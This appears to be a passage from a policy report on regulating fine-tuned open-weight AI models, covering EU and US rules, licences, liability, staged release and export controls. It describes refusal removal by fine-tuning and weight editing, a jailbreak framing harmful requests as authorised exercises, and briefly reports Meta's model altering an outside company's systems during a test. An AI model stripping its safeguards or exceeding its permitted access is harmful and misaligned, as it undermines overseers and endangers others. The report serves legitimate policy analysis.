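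Requiring developers to report large training runs would miss nearly all fine-tuning. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for most models. A typical fine-tuning job uses about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is 25 million times less. If the government lowered the threshold enough to cover such a job, it would receive a report every time someone used a single chip for an afternoon.

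Small jobs also have no distinctive pattern. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore hazardous biology knowledge to their filtered models, each attempt took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. A hospital that fine-tunes a model of the same size on as many medical articles would use the same chips for the same time, and quite possibly the same software. The jobs would differ only in their text, which the provider can't see without reading its customers' files.

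Identity checks would still help after an attack, because investigators who traced it to a rented server would have a name to start from. Having to give a name would also deter some people. False documents and front companies would weaken the checks, as they do in banking. The checks would cover more of the risk from very large models than from small ones, because fine-tuning Kimi K3 takes something like a server with eight of the newest chips, and far fewer people rent those than rent a single chip. A rule based on the rented machine's memory would cover these customers, while one based on total computing would miss them, but the memory rule would also cover every university department that rents the same server.

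A check also has to record the information the authorities need. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A small chip-rental company would find such verification much harder than Anthropic did.

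No identity check reaches someone who owns the hardware. The deepfake makers needed one graphics card, and a small language model needs little more.

### What the checks cost everyone else

Hosting sites are already inconsistent about which models they remove. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* found that Hugging Face had taken down models imitating the Chinese president's voice but left up similar ones of the American president. If governments expect hosts to judge which language models are dangerous, those decisions will be harder, and the public will be less likely to notice bad ones. A host should at least publish its reasons and hear appeals. Payment companies aren't accountable to a site's users at all, and when Tensor.Art gave in to pressure from them, it restricted legal pornography along with deepfakes.

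If hosting sites removed models whose safeguards have failed, research would suffer too. People who study these failures need such models, and they often share them so that others can repeat the work. A site could keep the models available to researchers who identify themselves, but a student without the backing of a well-known university may find it hard to get access.

Identity checks and data screening both reduce users' privacy. A startup may not want a training service to read its customer records, and a journalist fine-tuning a model on leaked documents has good reason not to hand over a passport. A service can screen text without keeping it, so it can promise to delete whatever it doesn't flag. It is harder to promise to delete passport copies, because the purpose of an identity check is to keep a record of who the user is.

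Manual checks would cost small developers the most relative to their spending on training. If an employee on $40 an hour spends 15 minutes checking a new customer's documents, the check costs $10, more than the training in a typical job. A large company can spread that cost over a thousand jobs, but a hobbyist adapting a model to a minority language would pay it for a single job and might not bother. This is a good reason to reserve manual checks for customers who rent the biggest machines, or whose finished models have gained knowledge that few ordinary jobs would give them.

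## Legal duties of those who modify a model

Governments can also put legal duties on those who modify a model. The EU has the most detailed rule on when a modifier takes on a developer's duties. The rule depends mainly on how much computing the modifier used, and a typical fine-tuning run uses about 1/500,000 of the threshold, even if it removes all of the model's refusals.

### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

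The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The Act's preamble says someone can fine-tune a model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when that person becomes a provider too.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), those who modify a model become providers only if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the EU AI Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is one of these if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can add others.

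The Commission uses training compute as its indicator of a significant change. A modifier can apply the test as follows:

1. Estimate the training compute of the original model and divide it by three.
2. Compare the result with the computing used for the modification. A modifier who used more normally counts as the provider of the modified model.
3. If there is no way to find out or estimate the original's training compute, use a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

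Training a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data takes roughly 10²³ computing operations. The Commission normally treats a model that generates language as general-purpose if its training used more than that.

Modifiers who don't know how much compute was used to train the original model usually face a stricter test, because the original is then assumed to have only just qualified for its class. But they can often estimate the compute from the number of weights and training tokens, and the Commission accepts a 30% margin of error.

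Modifiers needn't count the computing used to generate publicly available synthetic data, or to train a stronger model whose answers they use as examples, even though both can contribute to a derivative's capabilities. Read literally, the test also treats each modification separately. If four companies successively modified a model, each using a tenth of the original's training compute, they would add 40% in total, but none would be a provider.

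### The line applied to real fine-tuning runs

The table applies the test to the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier cost calculations and to the experiment in which O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore hazardous biology knowledge to a filtered model.

| Modification | Computing used (FLOP) | Line (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the 70-billion-weight model on 10 million tokens | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁴ | About 500,000 times below |
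| The same run, if the modifier can't estimate the original's training compute | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10²² | About 8,000 times below |
| Training a filtered 6.9-billion-weight model on 300 million tokens of biology | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 7.6 × 10²¹ | About 600 times below |
| Training the 70-billion-weight model on 5 trillion more tokens | 2 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ | At the line |

Removing refusals takes far fewer than 10 million tokens, so it could fall much further below the threshold than the first row suggests. The biology experiment is only an illustration, because its model was too small to count as general-purpose by the Commission's indicator. But it suggests that the test would miss attempts to add a dangerous ability as well as attempts to remove refusals.

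Reaching the threshold with the 70-billion-weight model would take about 170 years on a single data-centre chip, compared with three hours for the run in the first row. A well-funded company could still reach it with a model that was cheaper to train. A third of the chip-hours that OpenAI used to train its larger open model would cost about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour.

The European Commission deliberately set a high threshold for treating those who modify a model as providers. Its *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", so that most developers can build on existing models without heavy paperwork. According to the guidelines, few modifications may currently qualify, and the test is mainly forward-looking. The test works well for sparing small businesses but is poorly suited to finding dangerous derivatives.

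The Commission could try to go further without changing the Act. The underlying test is whether the modifier significantly changed the model, and the one-third threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could argue that a small fine-tuning run on a laboratory's pathogen data met the test. But the company would have a good reply, because the Commission tells modifiers in its own FAQ that they become providers specifically when they cross the threshold.

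### What the new provider has to do

A modifier who becomes a provider has to document the modification, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the new training data. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. These duties cover only what the modifier changed, so a company that fine-tunes a Llama model doesn't have to document Meta's original training.

Most of these duties have little to do with dangerous capabilities. If the modifier publishes the derivative for free under an open-source licence, and the model doesn't have systemic risk, the modifier doesn't even have to produce the documentation or appoint a representative, but still has to provide the copyright policy and the data summary.

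The safety duties apply when the original model has systemic risk. A modifier who exceeds the modification threshold becomes the provider of another model with systemic risk and must notify the Commission within two weeks. The new provider must also test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. An open-source licence does not exempt the provider from these duties.

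None of these duties applies to someone who fine-tunes a model at home and keeps it, because only someone who puts a model on the market counts as a provider. The Commission treats some internal use by businesses as putting a model on the market, such as running a model that is essential to a service they sell. But a criminal who keeps a modified model secret has no duties as a provider, however much computing he uses.

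*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who must keep the documentation accurate when a change falls below the threshold. Orrick thinks this implies that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it didn't make. That is hard to apply to open-weight models, since a provider such as Meta can't document derivatives it doesn't know about.

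It would be more workable to divide responsibility according to what the original provider can foresee. The Commission justifies putting safety duties on large modifiers partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how they will change the risk. By the same reasoning, the original provider should plan for changes it can foresee, and any developer can foresee that someone will spend a few dollars to remove a model's refusals.

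### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties of providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the EU market then have until August 2027 to comply. A package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, has postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, but the Commission began enforcing the duties of general-purpose model providers on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission can now demand information, test models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to recall a model from the market, though a recall wouldn't remove copies that people had already downloaded.

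The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq reports that one set of requests concerned safety and security, and another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. The Commission hasn't named the recipients of the safety requests, so outsiders can't tell whether any went to a modifier.

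*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents. It also describes an open letter urging the EU to follow its requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines, which suggests that the EU had not yet taken those steps. The letter also called for the EU to check companies' reports of their own computing. Such checks would also matter for the one-third threshold, because the modifier does the calculation.

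### Measuring the change in capability instead

The law could instead make someone a provider if their fine-tuning raised a model's dangerous capability by a set amount, however much compute it used. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability and has left open the option of using test scores in future to decide which models are general-purpose. Compute still has a big practical advantage, because a modifier can work it out before starting, without testing anything.

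A rule based on capability would first have to distinguish real gains in ability from weakened refusals. If testers score a model's normal responses, removing its refusals looks like a huge gain in ability. Modifiers often weaken refusals by accident, so a rule that counted this as a gain would classify many harmless modifiers as providers.

Testers could remove the refusals from both the original and the derivative before comparing them, so that the rule would apply only to new ability, such as a sharp rise in knowledge of virology. This definition is better because a careful audit of the original already covers what an "uncensored" copy can do.

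A separate rule could cover people who deliberately publish models without safeguards, since unskilled users then don't have to remove the safeguards themselves. According to a California Assembly analysis, one version of SB 1047, a bill the state's governor vetoed in 2024, defined modification broadly to include fine-tuning, removing safeguards and giving a model access to tools. Under the bill, a state agency would also have set a separate computing threshold for fine-tuned models.

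Modifiers are still a poor choice to do the measuring. A multiple-choice test might cost only $5, but a hobbyist may not know how to remove refusals for a fair comparison, and a modifier who wants to avoid legal duties has a reason to test badly. The authorities are more trustworthy but can test far fewer models. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building secure facilities to examine the most advanced models itself. These would be useful for a few dozen models but not for thousands of derivatives.

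Training services are better placed, since they can compare a model before and after training. They could report sharp rises in dangerous capabilities to the authorities, which would then examine those derivatives thoroughly. Modifiers who use their own machines would escape this check, but hosting sites could run it on any models they publish. Their unpublished models would go untested, though the computing rule doesn't cover most of those either.

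### How three American states count fine-tuning

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 apply to frontier models. California and Illinois define these as models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in California's law and New York's amended law. Illinois also requires an independent audit.

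Later fine-tuning counts towards the threshold. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that California adds the computing used for the original training to the computing used for later fine-tuning or modifications. The Illinois General Assembly's bill text uses the same kind of total and specifies that the later changes are those "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

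That phrase doesn't make clear what happens when someone other than the original developer modifies a model. Suppose a company publishes a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a student fine-tunes it for a few dollars. The student becomes a frontier developer if the company's training counts towards the student's total, but not if only the student's own computing counts.

The narrower reading seems more likely for the student, because Illinois defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model using that much computing power. A company that makes large changes to a model has more reason to worry. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) advises companies that train or "substantially modify" large models to treat SB 53 as a near-term priority.

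On the broader reading, a company could have duties in Illinois but not in the EU. For example, it might take an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and add another 2 × 10²⁵. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ is above the Illinois threshold, but the added compute is only 22% of the compute used to train the original model, which is below the EU's threshold of one third.

Even on that reading, the heaviest duties would not apply to the student. In Illinois, they apply to large frontier developers, which McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes as businesses with annual revenue above $500 million.

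The question of whose computing counts may not matter much yet for open-weight models. The 70-billion-weight model in the example used about a sixteenth of the computing needed to reach the threshold. Kimi K3, with about 104 billion active weights, would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach it, more than ten times as many as in the example. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says only a handful of models of any kind exceed the threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If some of those are open-weight, legislators should settle the question before then.

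### Whether to regulate modifiers directly

The best argument for putting duties on modifiers is that they know things nobody else does. In the earlier example of a company that spends $5 million teaching a model molecular biology, the original developer can't test the result in advance, but the company has the data, the model and enough money for a proper evaluation. If only the original developer has duties, nobody has to evaluate the modified model before the company publishes its weights.

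Direct duties would also give authorities a legal basis to act against a business that openly sells dangerous modified models. Authorities could act before any harm occurred, without having to prove that the business helped a particular criminal.

The case against these duties begins with the large number of modifiers, some of whom are hard to identify. Malicious modifiers would ignore the paperwork, leaving only conscientious ones to do it. If documenting a derivative took ten hours at $40 an hour, it would cost $400, over 50 times as much as a $7.40 training run. Many modifiers would stop publishing their work, including people whose models are harmless. Modifiers also need information from the original developer to assess the risks, and the developer may not have published enough.

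In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung compare regulating modifiers directly with two alternatives. Governments could issue voluntary guidance to modifiers, or they could require the original developers to reduce the risks that modification creates. They recommend both alternatives and say that direct regulation may be needed later. They also suggest criteria for regulating only some modifiers.

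The paper's comparisons with other industries help show when each approach works. Aviation authorities certify modifications to aircraft, which is practical because aircraft are registered and few workshops can alter them. Chemical and food regulators rely partly on controls at the supplier, which can prevent misuse further down the supply chain. A company retraining a frontier model is more like the aircraft workshop. A hobbyist is more like someone who buys a chemical, except that an open-weight developer, unlike a chemical supplier, cannot cut off access once it has released the model.

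That difference limits what duties on original developers can achieve once a model is public. Regulators could therefore place direct duties on the few modifiers who spend heavily on computing or use specialist hazardous data, and rely on the original developer's tests for everyone else. The current EU threshold covers some of these modifiers, but it would miss a small company that used a dangerous dataset and spent little on computing.

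### Licences

A developer can also impose duties through a licence that lets people use the weights only if they obey certain rules. But Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face had permissive licences, which let people use and alter them for nearly any purpose. Another 17.8% had custom licences that included rules on use.

Some developers try to combine a usage policy with a permissive licence. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models but releases most of them under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that grants broad rights to use and modify the work. Chae and colleagues argue that this licence leaves no legal room for the policy's restrictions. The model cards don't mention the policy, so many users won't know it exists. American courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms that a website links to without making sure users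 have seen them.

It is also unclear whether a developer has any rights over the weights to license. These licences rest on copyright, which requires a human author, but an algorithm sets the weights. If courts decide that copyright doesn't protect weights, a developer would have to rely on contract, which normally binds only people who agreed to it. Someone who gets a copy from a third party may have agreed to nothing, and people who upload modified versions often don't list the original restrictions.

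A model can also lose its open-source status if its licence bans dangerous uses, depending on whose definition applies. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition, doesn't allow licences to exclude any field of use. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence can restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety and still qualify for the AI Act's exemptions, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate. A developer may also verify users' identities before they download the model, but must then let them redistribute it, so verification may cover only the first person to get each copy.

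Licences are most useful against identifiable companies with assets and customers who ask about compliance. They do little against someone planning a cyberattack, who already risks prison and won't be deterred by a claim for breach of licence.

### Who pays when a derivative causes harm

Suppose criminals use a fine-tuned model with its safeguards removed to break into a hospital's network, and the hospital wants compensation. The criminals are liable but may be unidentified or abroad. It is unsettled whether the hospital could recover anything from the person who modified the model or from the original developer.

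In an ordinary negligence claim, the hospital would have to prove that the criminals used that particular derivative, but investigators often can't identify the model behind an attack. The hospital would also need to show that the derivative made a difference, and the modifier could reply that thousands of similar models were available. The hospital would have to answer this argument about marginal risk with evidence about a single attack. A court might also decide that the criminals' own choices broke the causal link between the modifier's conduct and the harm. Publishing a model as "uncensored" would make it harder for the modifier to claim that misuse was unforeseeable, but a student who published it under a pseudonym probably couldn't pay for the damage.

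The original developer has more money than whoever modified the model, and a better defence, since it can point out that somebody else removed the safeguards. That defence weakens as evidence grows that anyone can remove them for a few dollars. A developer that never tested how its model behaves after fine-tuning might have to explain why it ignored a well-known risk.

The AI laws do little to answer these questions. The Commission's guidelines expressly exclude liability, and McDermott notes that the Illinois bill gives private individuals no right to sue. Legislators have also described the necessary link to harm in different ways. According to the California Assembly, SB 53 addresses a foreseeable risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to a catastrophe. The Future of Privacy Forum says the bill that became New York's RAISE Act required harm to be a "probable consequence"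 of the developer's activities. If one person in a million who download a model uses it to kill, the developer may have contributed materially to the deaths, even though they were not a probable consequence of publishing it.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it can be liable as if it were the manufacturer. However, the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would probably protect many hobbyists. Courts would also have to decide whether doing what a criminal asked makes a model defective.

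## Decisions before release: staged access, withheld weights and export rules

Courts, hosting sites and testers can respond after a developer publishes a model's weights, but none of them can get every copy back. A company can keep a model closed and publish it later, but it can't reverse publication. Tse and colleagues treat this asymmetry as one of the defining features of open-weight risk. Weaker oversight after publication makes what the developer finds out beforehand more important.

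### What a delay can achieve

Suppose a company could publish a model today or spend T weeks testing it first. The delay is worthwhile if

p × d × L + h > b × T

Here p is the probability that publishing would be a serious mistake, d is the chance that the tests reveal this and the company then withholds the weights, and L is the loss it avoids by doing so. The term h is the value of whatever defenders fix in the meantime, and b is what users lose for each week without the weights.

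If p = 1%, d = 50% and L = $1 billion, the left side comes to $5 million even if defenders fix nothing. If users lose $1 million a week, a two-week delay costs $2 million, so the company should wait. These numbers are invented. In practice, d is zero if a company will publish on a fixed date whatever the tests find, and then only the defenders' repairs can justify the delay. L is smaller if people can already download something equally dangerous.

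### From hosted access to free download

*A Safe Path to Open Weights* (Thinking Machines, July 2026) proposes that developers widen access in stages, choosing at each point the most open option the evidence supports. The table lists its stages and adds controlled download for approved users, an option Tse and colleagues include.

| Stage | What the developer can learn | Can it withdraw access? |
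|---|---|---|
| Hosted access for vetted defenders | Which real systems the model can break into | Yes |
| Hosted access for the public | What people try to misuse the model for | Yes |
| Hosted fine-tuning | What customers' own data adds to the model, and how far it weakens the safeguards | Yes, if the original weights stay with the provider |
| Access to the internals for vetted researchers | How easily the safeguards come off, and how dangerous the model could become | Yes, if researchers work on the developer's machines |
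| Download for approved users | How the model performs on other people's hardware | Only by contract, and not from anyone who gets a leaked copy |
| Free download | Whatever users choose to report | No |

Anthropic began at the top of this list with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations for defensive work. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026).

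Offering a model through a public hosted service lets the developer see how people misuse it when their use is monitored. The developer learns less about patient attackers, who can wait until the weights are released.

Hosted fine-tuning is the most open stage of release that a developer can still reverse. Customers who export a LoRA correction can't use it elsewhere unless the original weights are published. Thinking Machines acknowledges that this stage allows worse misuse than ordinary hosted access. The company also sells hosted fine-tuning, so it benefits if other developers adopt this stage.

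Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers might eventually share some weights only with verified users. This kind of controlled download can fail even if each recipient is unlikely to leak the weights. If 200 approved organisations each have an independent 1% chance of a leak, the probability that at least one of them leaks the weights is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Controlled download could work for a few dozen laboratories with good security, but probably not for every company that wants a copy.

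Thinking Machines has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving a model to the next stage or stopping it, but it plans to publish criteria. Until a developer has such criteria, outsiders can't easily tell whether a release is staged or just delayed.

### How Thinking Machines decided to publish Inkling

When Thinking Machines published Inkling in July, it held back the weights of the smaller Inkling-Small until it had tested them, Axios reported. It ran its own tests on both models and gave four outside organisations early access. One of them, FAR.AI, tried to draw out abilities related to weapons and cyberattacks, and another, Apollo Research, looked for scheming and sabotage.

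The company also fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests. The altered versions did no better on its weapons and cyber tests than other open-weight models, and the company concluded that publishing the models was unlikely to add material risk.

This test was narrower than OpenAI's test of gpt-oss. Thinking Machines describes training the models to stop refusing, whereas OpenAI also trained its model on biology and hacking. The result is therefore good evidence about the capabilities Inkling already had, but weaker evidence about what someone could add by fine-tuning it with specialist data. Thinking Machines says its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier, where comparison with existing open models will be less reassuring.

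### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was a harder case because its cyberattack abilities were close to the frontier. The company announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights, saying it would spend two weeks testing and strengthening the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments first. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that a Concordia AI researcher told Reuters that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Concordia AI wrote its risk framework with Z.AI, so it isn't a disinterested judge.

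Z.AI reports in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's cyber ability grew faster than it expected as it scaled up the last phase of training. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.AI attributes every improvement to training after pretraining.

| Test (Z.AI's own scores) | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench: developing attacks on real flaws | 24.4 | 54.4 |
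| ExploitGym: tasks solved out of 869, with six hours for each | 39 | 130 |

GLM-5.2's weights had been public since 16 June. A team with Z.AI's methods and data could presumably have trained that model to do much of what GLM-5.3 does, whether or not Z.AI published the new weights. Few teams have those resources. Still, the example shows how much more dangerous further training can make a model. By contrast, gpt-oss hardly improved at hacking when OpenAI trained it on a few hundred exercises.

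Z.AI published the weights in late August, three days before its own deadline according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. A company can still change its mind after announcing a release date, but the delay looks more like time for defenders to prepare than a test that could have stopped the release.

The two-week head start was short. Z.AI's public list covered 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, or about nine per project. Many such projects depend on volunteers, who would struggle to fix that many in two weeks. Z.AI also started scanning projects whose maintainers wanted help, which could be more useful than the delay.

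The strengthened safeguards didn't last, and Kumari reports that several developers released modified versions of the model within days. When Anthropic tested the model, it refused a direct malicious request but engaged 64% of the time when the researchers called the request an authorised security exercise. After they edited the weights to remove refusals, it engaged every time. The edit reduced refusals from above 90% to 2–3% on two of three sets of harmful requests, while the model's general scientific ability stayed broadly the same.

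Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3 on attacks against the part of Google Chrome that runs web pages' code. The model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public, succeeded in 56. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into a working attack for $20.40, with 20 minutes of a researcher's attention. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 refused none of its offensive tasks and completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate, slightly different test.

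The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights were released. It judged the model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and about four months behind the leading American models. CAISI had finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 within 22 days of that model's release. Both assessments could help defenders prepare, but they came too late to affect the decisions to release the weights.

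### Withheld weights and reduced abilities

Other Chinese developers have gone further. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen model without its weights. This is a substantial change because Qwen has been one of the most downloaded open-weight families. The decision followed a government proposal to ban some AI exports, but withholding weights also keeps paying customers on Alibaba's servers, and the timing alone doesn't show which reason mattered more. Earlier Qwen models with published weights remain available.

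Tencent and Moonshot instead reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological abilities, would reach a point where they could do real harm. Ding and Anderson don't describe how either company made its reductions, and the method largely determines whether someone could restore the abilities with further training.

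Fine-tuning would probably undo refusals and unlearning quickly. Filtering the pretraining data should remain effective for longer, though perhaps less so for hacking than for biology. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety firm Fangcun AI, called removing offensive cyber material from training a good balance of cost and effectiveness, but "not perfect".

Kimi K3.1 Pro would be fairly simple to test directly because Tinker offers it for fine-tuning. Testers could remove the refusals from both K3 and K3.1 Pro and compare their scores on ExploitBench, where Z.AI measured 32.2 for K3. They could then train K3.1 Pro on hacking exercises and record how much training it needs to match K3. If it needed only a few hundred steps, the reduction in its hacking ability would be little better as a safeguard than a refusal.

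For now, an attacker would find it easier to use an older model than to restore a new model's reduced cyber abilities. K3 is still available with its original abilities, and so is GLM-5.3, which scored higher than K3 on all three tests in the table. Reducing a new model's cyber abilities will matter more when its general skills are so far ahead of these older models that an attacker would gain by restoring what was removed.

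### China's draft export rules

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's export control list. The draft would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The public could comment until 15 November, but exporters had to start registering exports of all 40 immediately, before the rules became final. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the list.

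Reports differ about which models the draft covers. Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, an Associated Press story, describes a ban on exporting the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and possible restrictions on models with at least 2 trillion weights or world-leading abilities. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes restrictions on models trained on "important data" that also meet a size or ranking threshold. Under the second description, a 3-trillion-weight model trained only on ordinary web pages might not be restricted.

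*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) cites the South China Morning Post in reporting that the draft also includes a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is above the draft's size threshold. GLM-5.3, with about 753 billion, is far below it, although it was the most cyber-capable open-weight model CAISI had seen. The draft might still cover a model like GLM-5.3 if it met the compute threshold or ranked in the world's top ten.

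The rules may also be less strict on open weights than headlines suggest. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and The Straits Times reports that exports involving open-source AI could be streamlined, for example through automatic licences. An automatic licence would give the government a record of each release but wouldn't require anyone to test the model. It is also unclear when publishing a file counts as an export, since the system was designed for transactions such as company sales and licensing deals.

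The draft can't explain everything Chinese developers have done. Z.AI delayed GLM-5.3 two months before the ministries published it.

### Testing and export controls in the United States

MacCarthy criticizes the American voluntary review of AI models, which apparently leaves out open-weight models. He attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association against possible restrictions on Chinese open models. He agrees with them that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but he thinks publishing a model's weights shouldn't exempt its developer from safety tests. He cites Meta, which disclosed that its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had altered an outside company's systems during a test. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason for that version to get less scrutiny.

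Critics reply that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can remove a closed model's safeguards too, but this is a weak answer because the provider of a closed model can respond when that happens. A stronger answer would be to call for tests of the model's capabilities with its refusals already removed, since those tests remain informative however many people remove the released version's safeguards.

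He also wants the government to require models from any country to pass safety tests before entering the American market, and to ban those that fail. This would give foreign developers a commercial reason to cooperate, although those with few American customers could ignore the requirement.

Export controls are the other tool under discussion. A US rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of some closed models' weights but excluded published weights, so a company could have avoided the control by publishing its model's weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025. In June 2026 it used export powers against two of Anthropic's hosted models, and later lifted the restrictions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since said that sanctions are "on the table" in the dispute over Chinese models, according to an article in Lawfare.

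Applying export controls to open weights would require developers to check who each user is. An article in Just Security argues that this would destroy open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States, and it recommends judging models case by case. Khawam thinks export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

### The free-speech objection

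Requiring American developers to get a licence before they publish weights may conflict with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. US courts are especially suspicious of requirements to get permission before publishing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court ruled that the amendment protects computer source code.

Model weights are less clearly speech than source code is. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, whereas an algorithm produces weights and nobody can read them in the same way, though researchers do learn from studying them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections.

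The Supreme Court described protections of this kind in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor must bear the burden of proof and, within a short, fixed time, either approve the film or go to court, and the court must decide promptly. Under similar rules for weights, an agency couldn't block a release by leaving the tests unfinished. It would need enough staff to test a model in weeks, and it would need evidence about that particular model to block its release.

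### The dispute over restricting open weights

Anthropic argues that governments should independently test sufficiently capable models, including successors to GLM-5.3, and that developers should put safeguards around advanced cyber abilities. Limits based on such tests would not affect nearly all open models, only the few for which a mistake would be serious and permanent. The tests would be useful only if they came before publication. GLM-5.3 supports this case because it came close to Mythos Preview in one of Anthropic's tests, and anyone can now download it and make it stop refusing.

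Supporters of open weights can point to GLM-5.2, the same company's previous model. When OpenAI's models were involved in a breach at Hugging Face, the site used GLM-5.2 to investigate because guardrails had prevented leading American models from helping, Axios reports. Defenders with their own copy of a model don't need a provider's permission in an emergency, when a hosted model's rules can block their work.

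They also doubt that restrictions in one country would reduce the danger, since an American limit would not have stopped Z.AI. Most governments, universities and startups can't afford to build frontier models, and another article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open models would lead them to build on Chinese ones. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning the US government against broad restrictions. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely.

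These arguments are strong against a blanket ban but weaker against testing. A government can test models before release and would presumably approve most of them. The objection about other countries is harder to answer, because a dangerous model from a developer outside the testing system would spread just as widely.

Closed laboratories would also gain commercially from restrictions on open models, which compete with the access they sell. *Open Models, Closed Minds* was a reply to Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI. He had called open weights "inherently decelerationist" because, in his view, they discourage investment in frontier models. That argument is about developers' returns and has little to do with whether a model is dangerous. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* recounts an August warning from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about open models with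 cyber skills near the frontier. His argument was about safety, but he has the same commercial interest.

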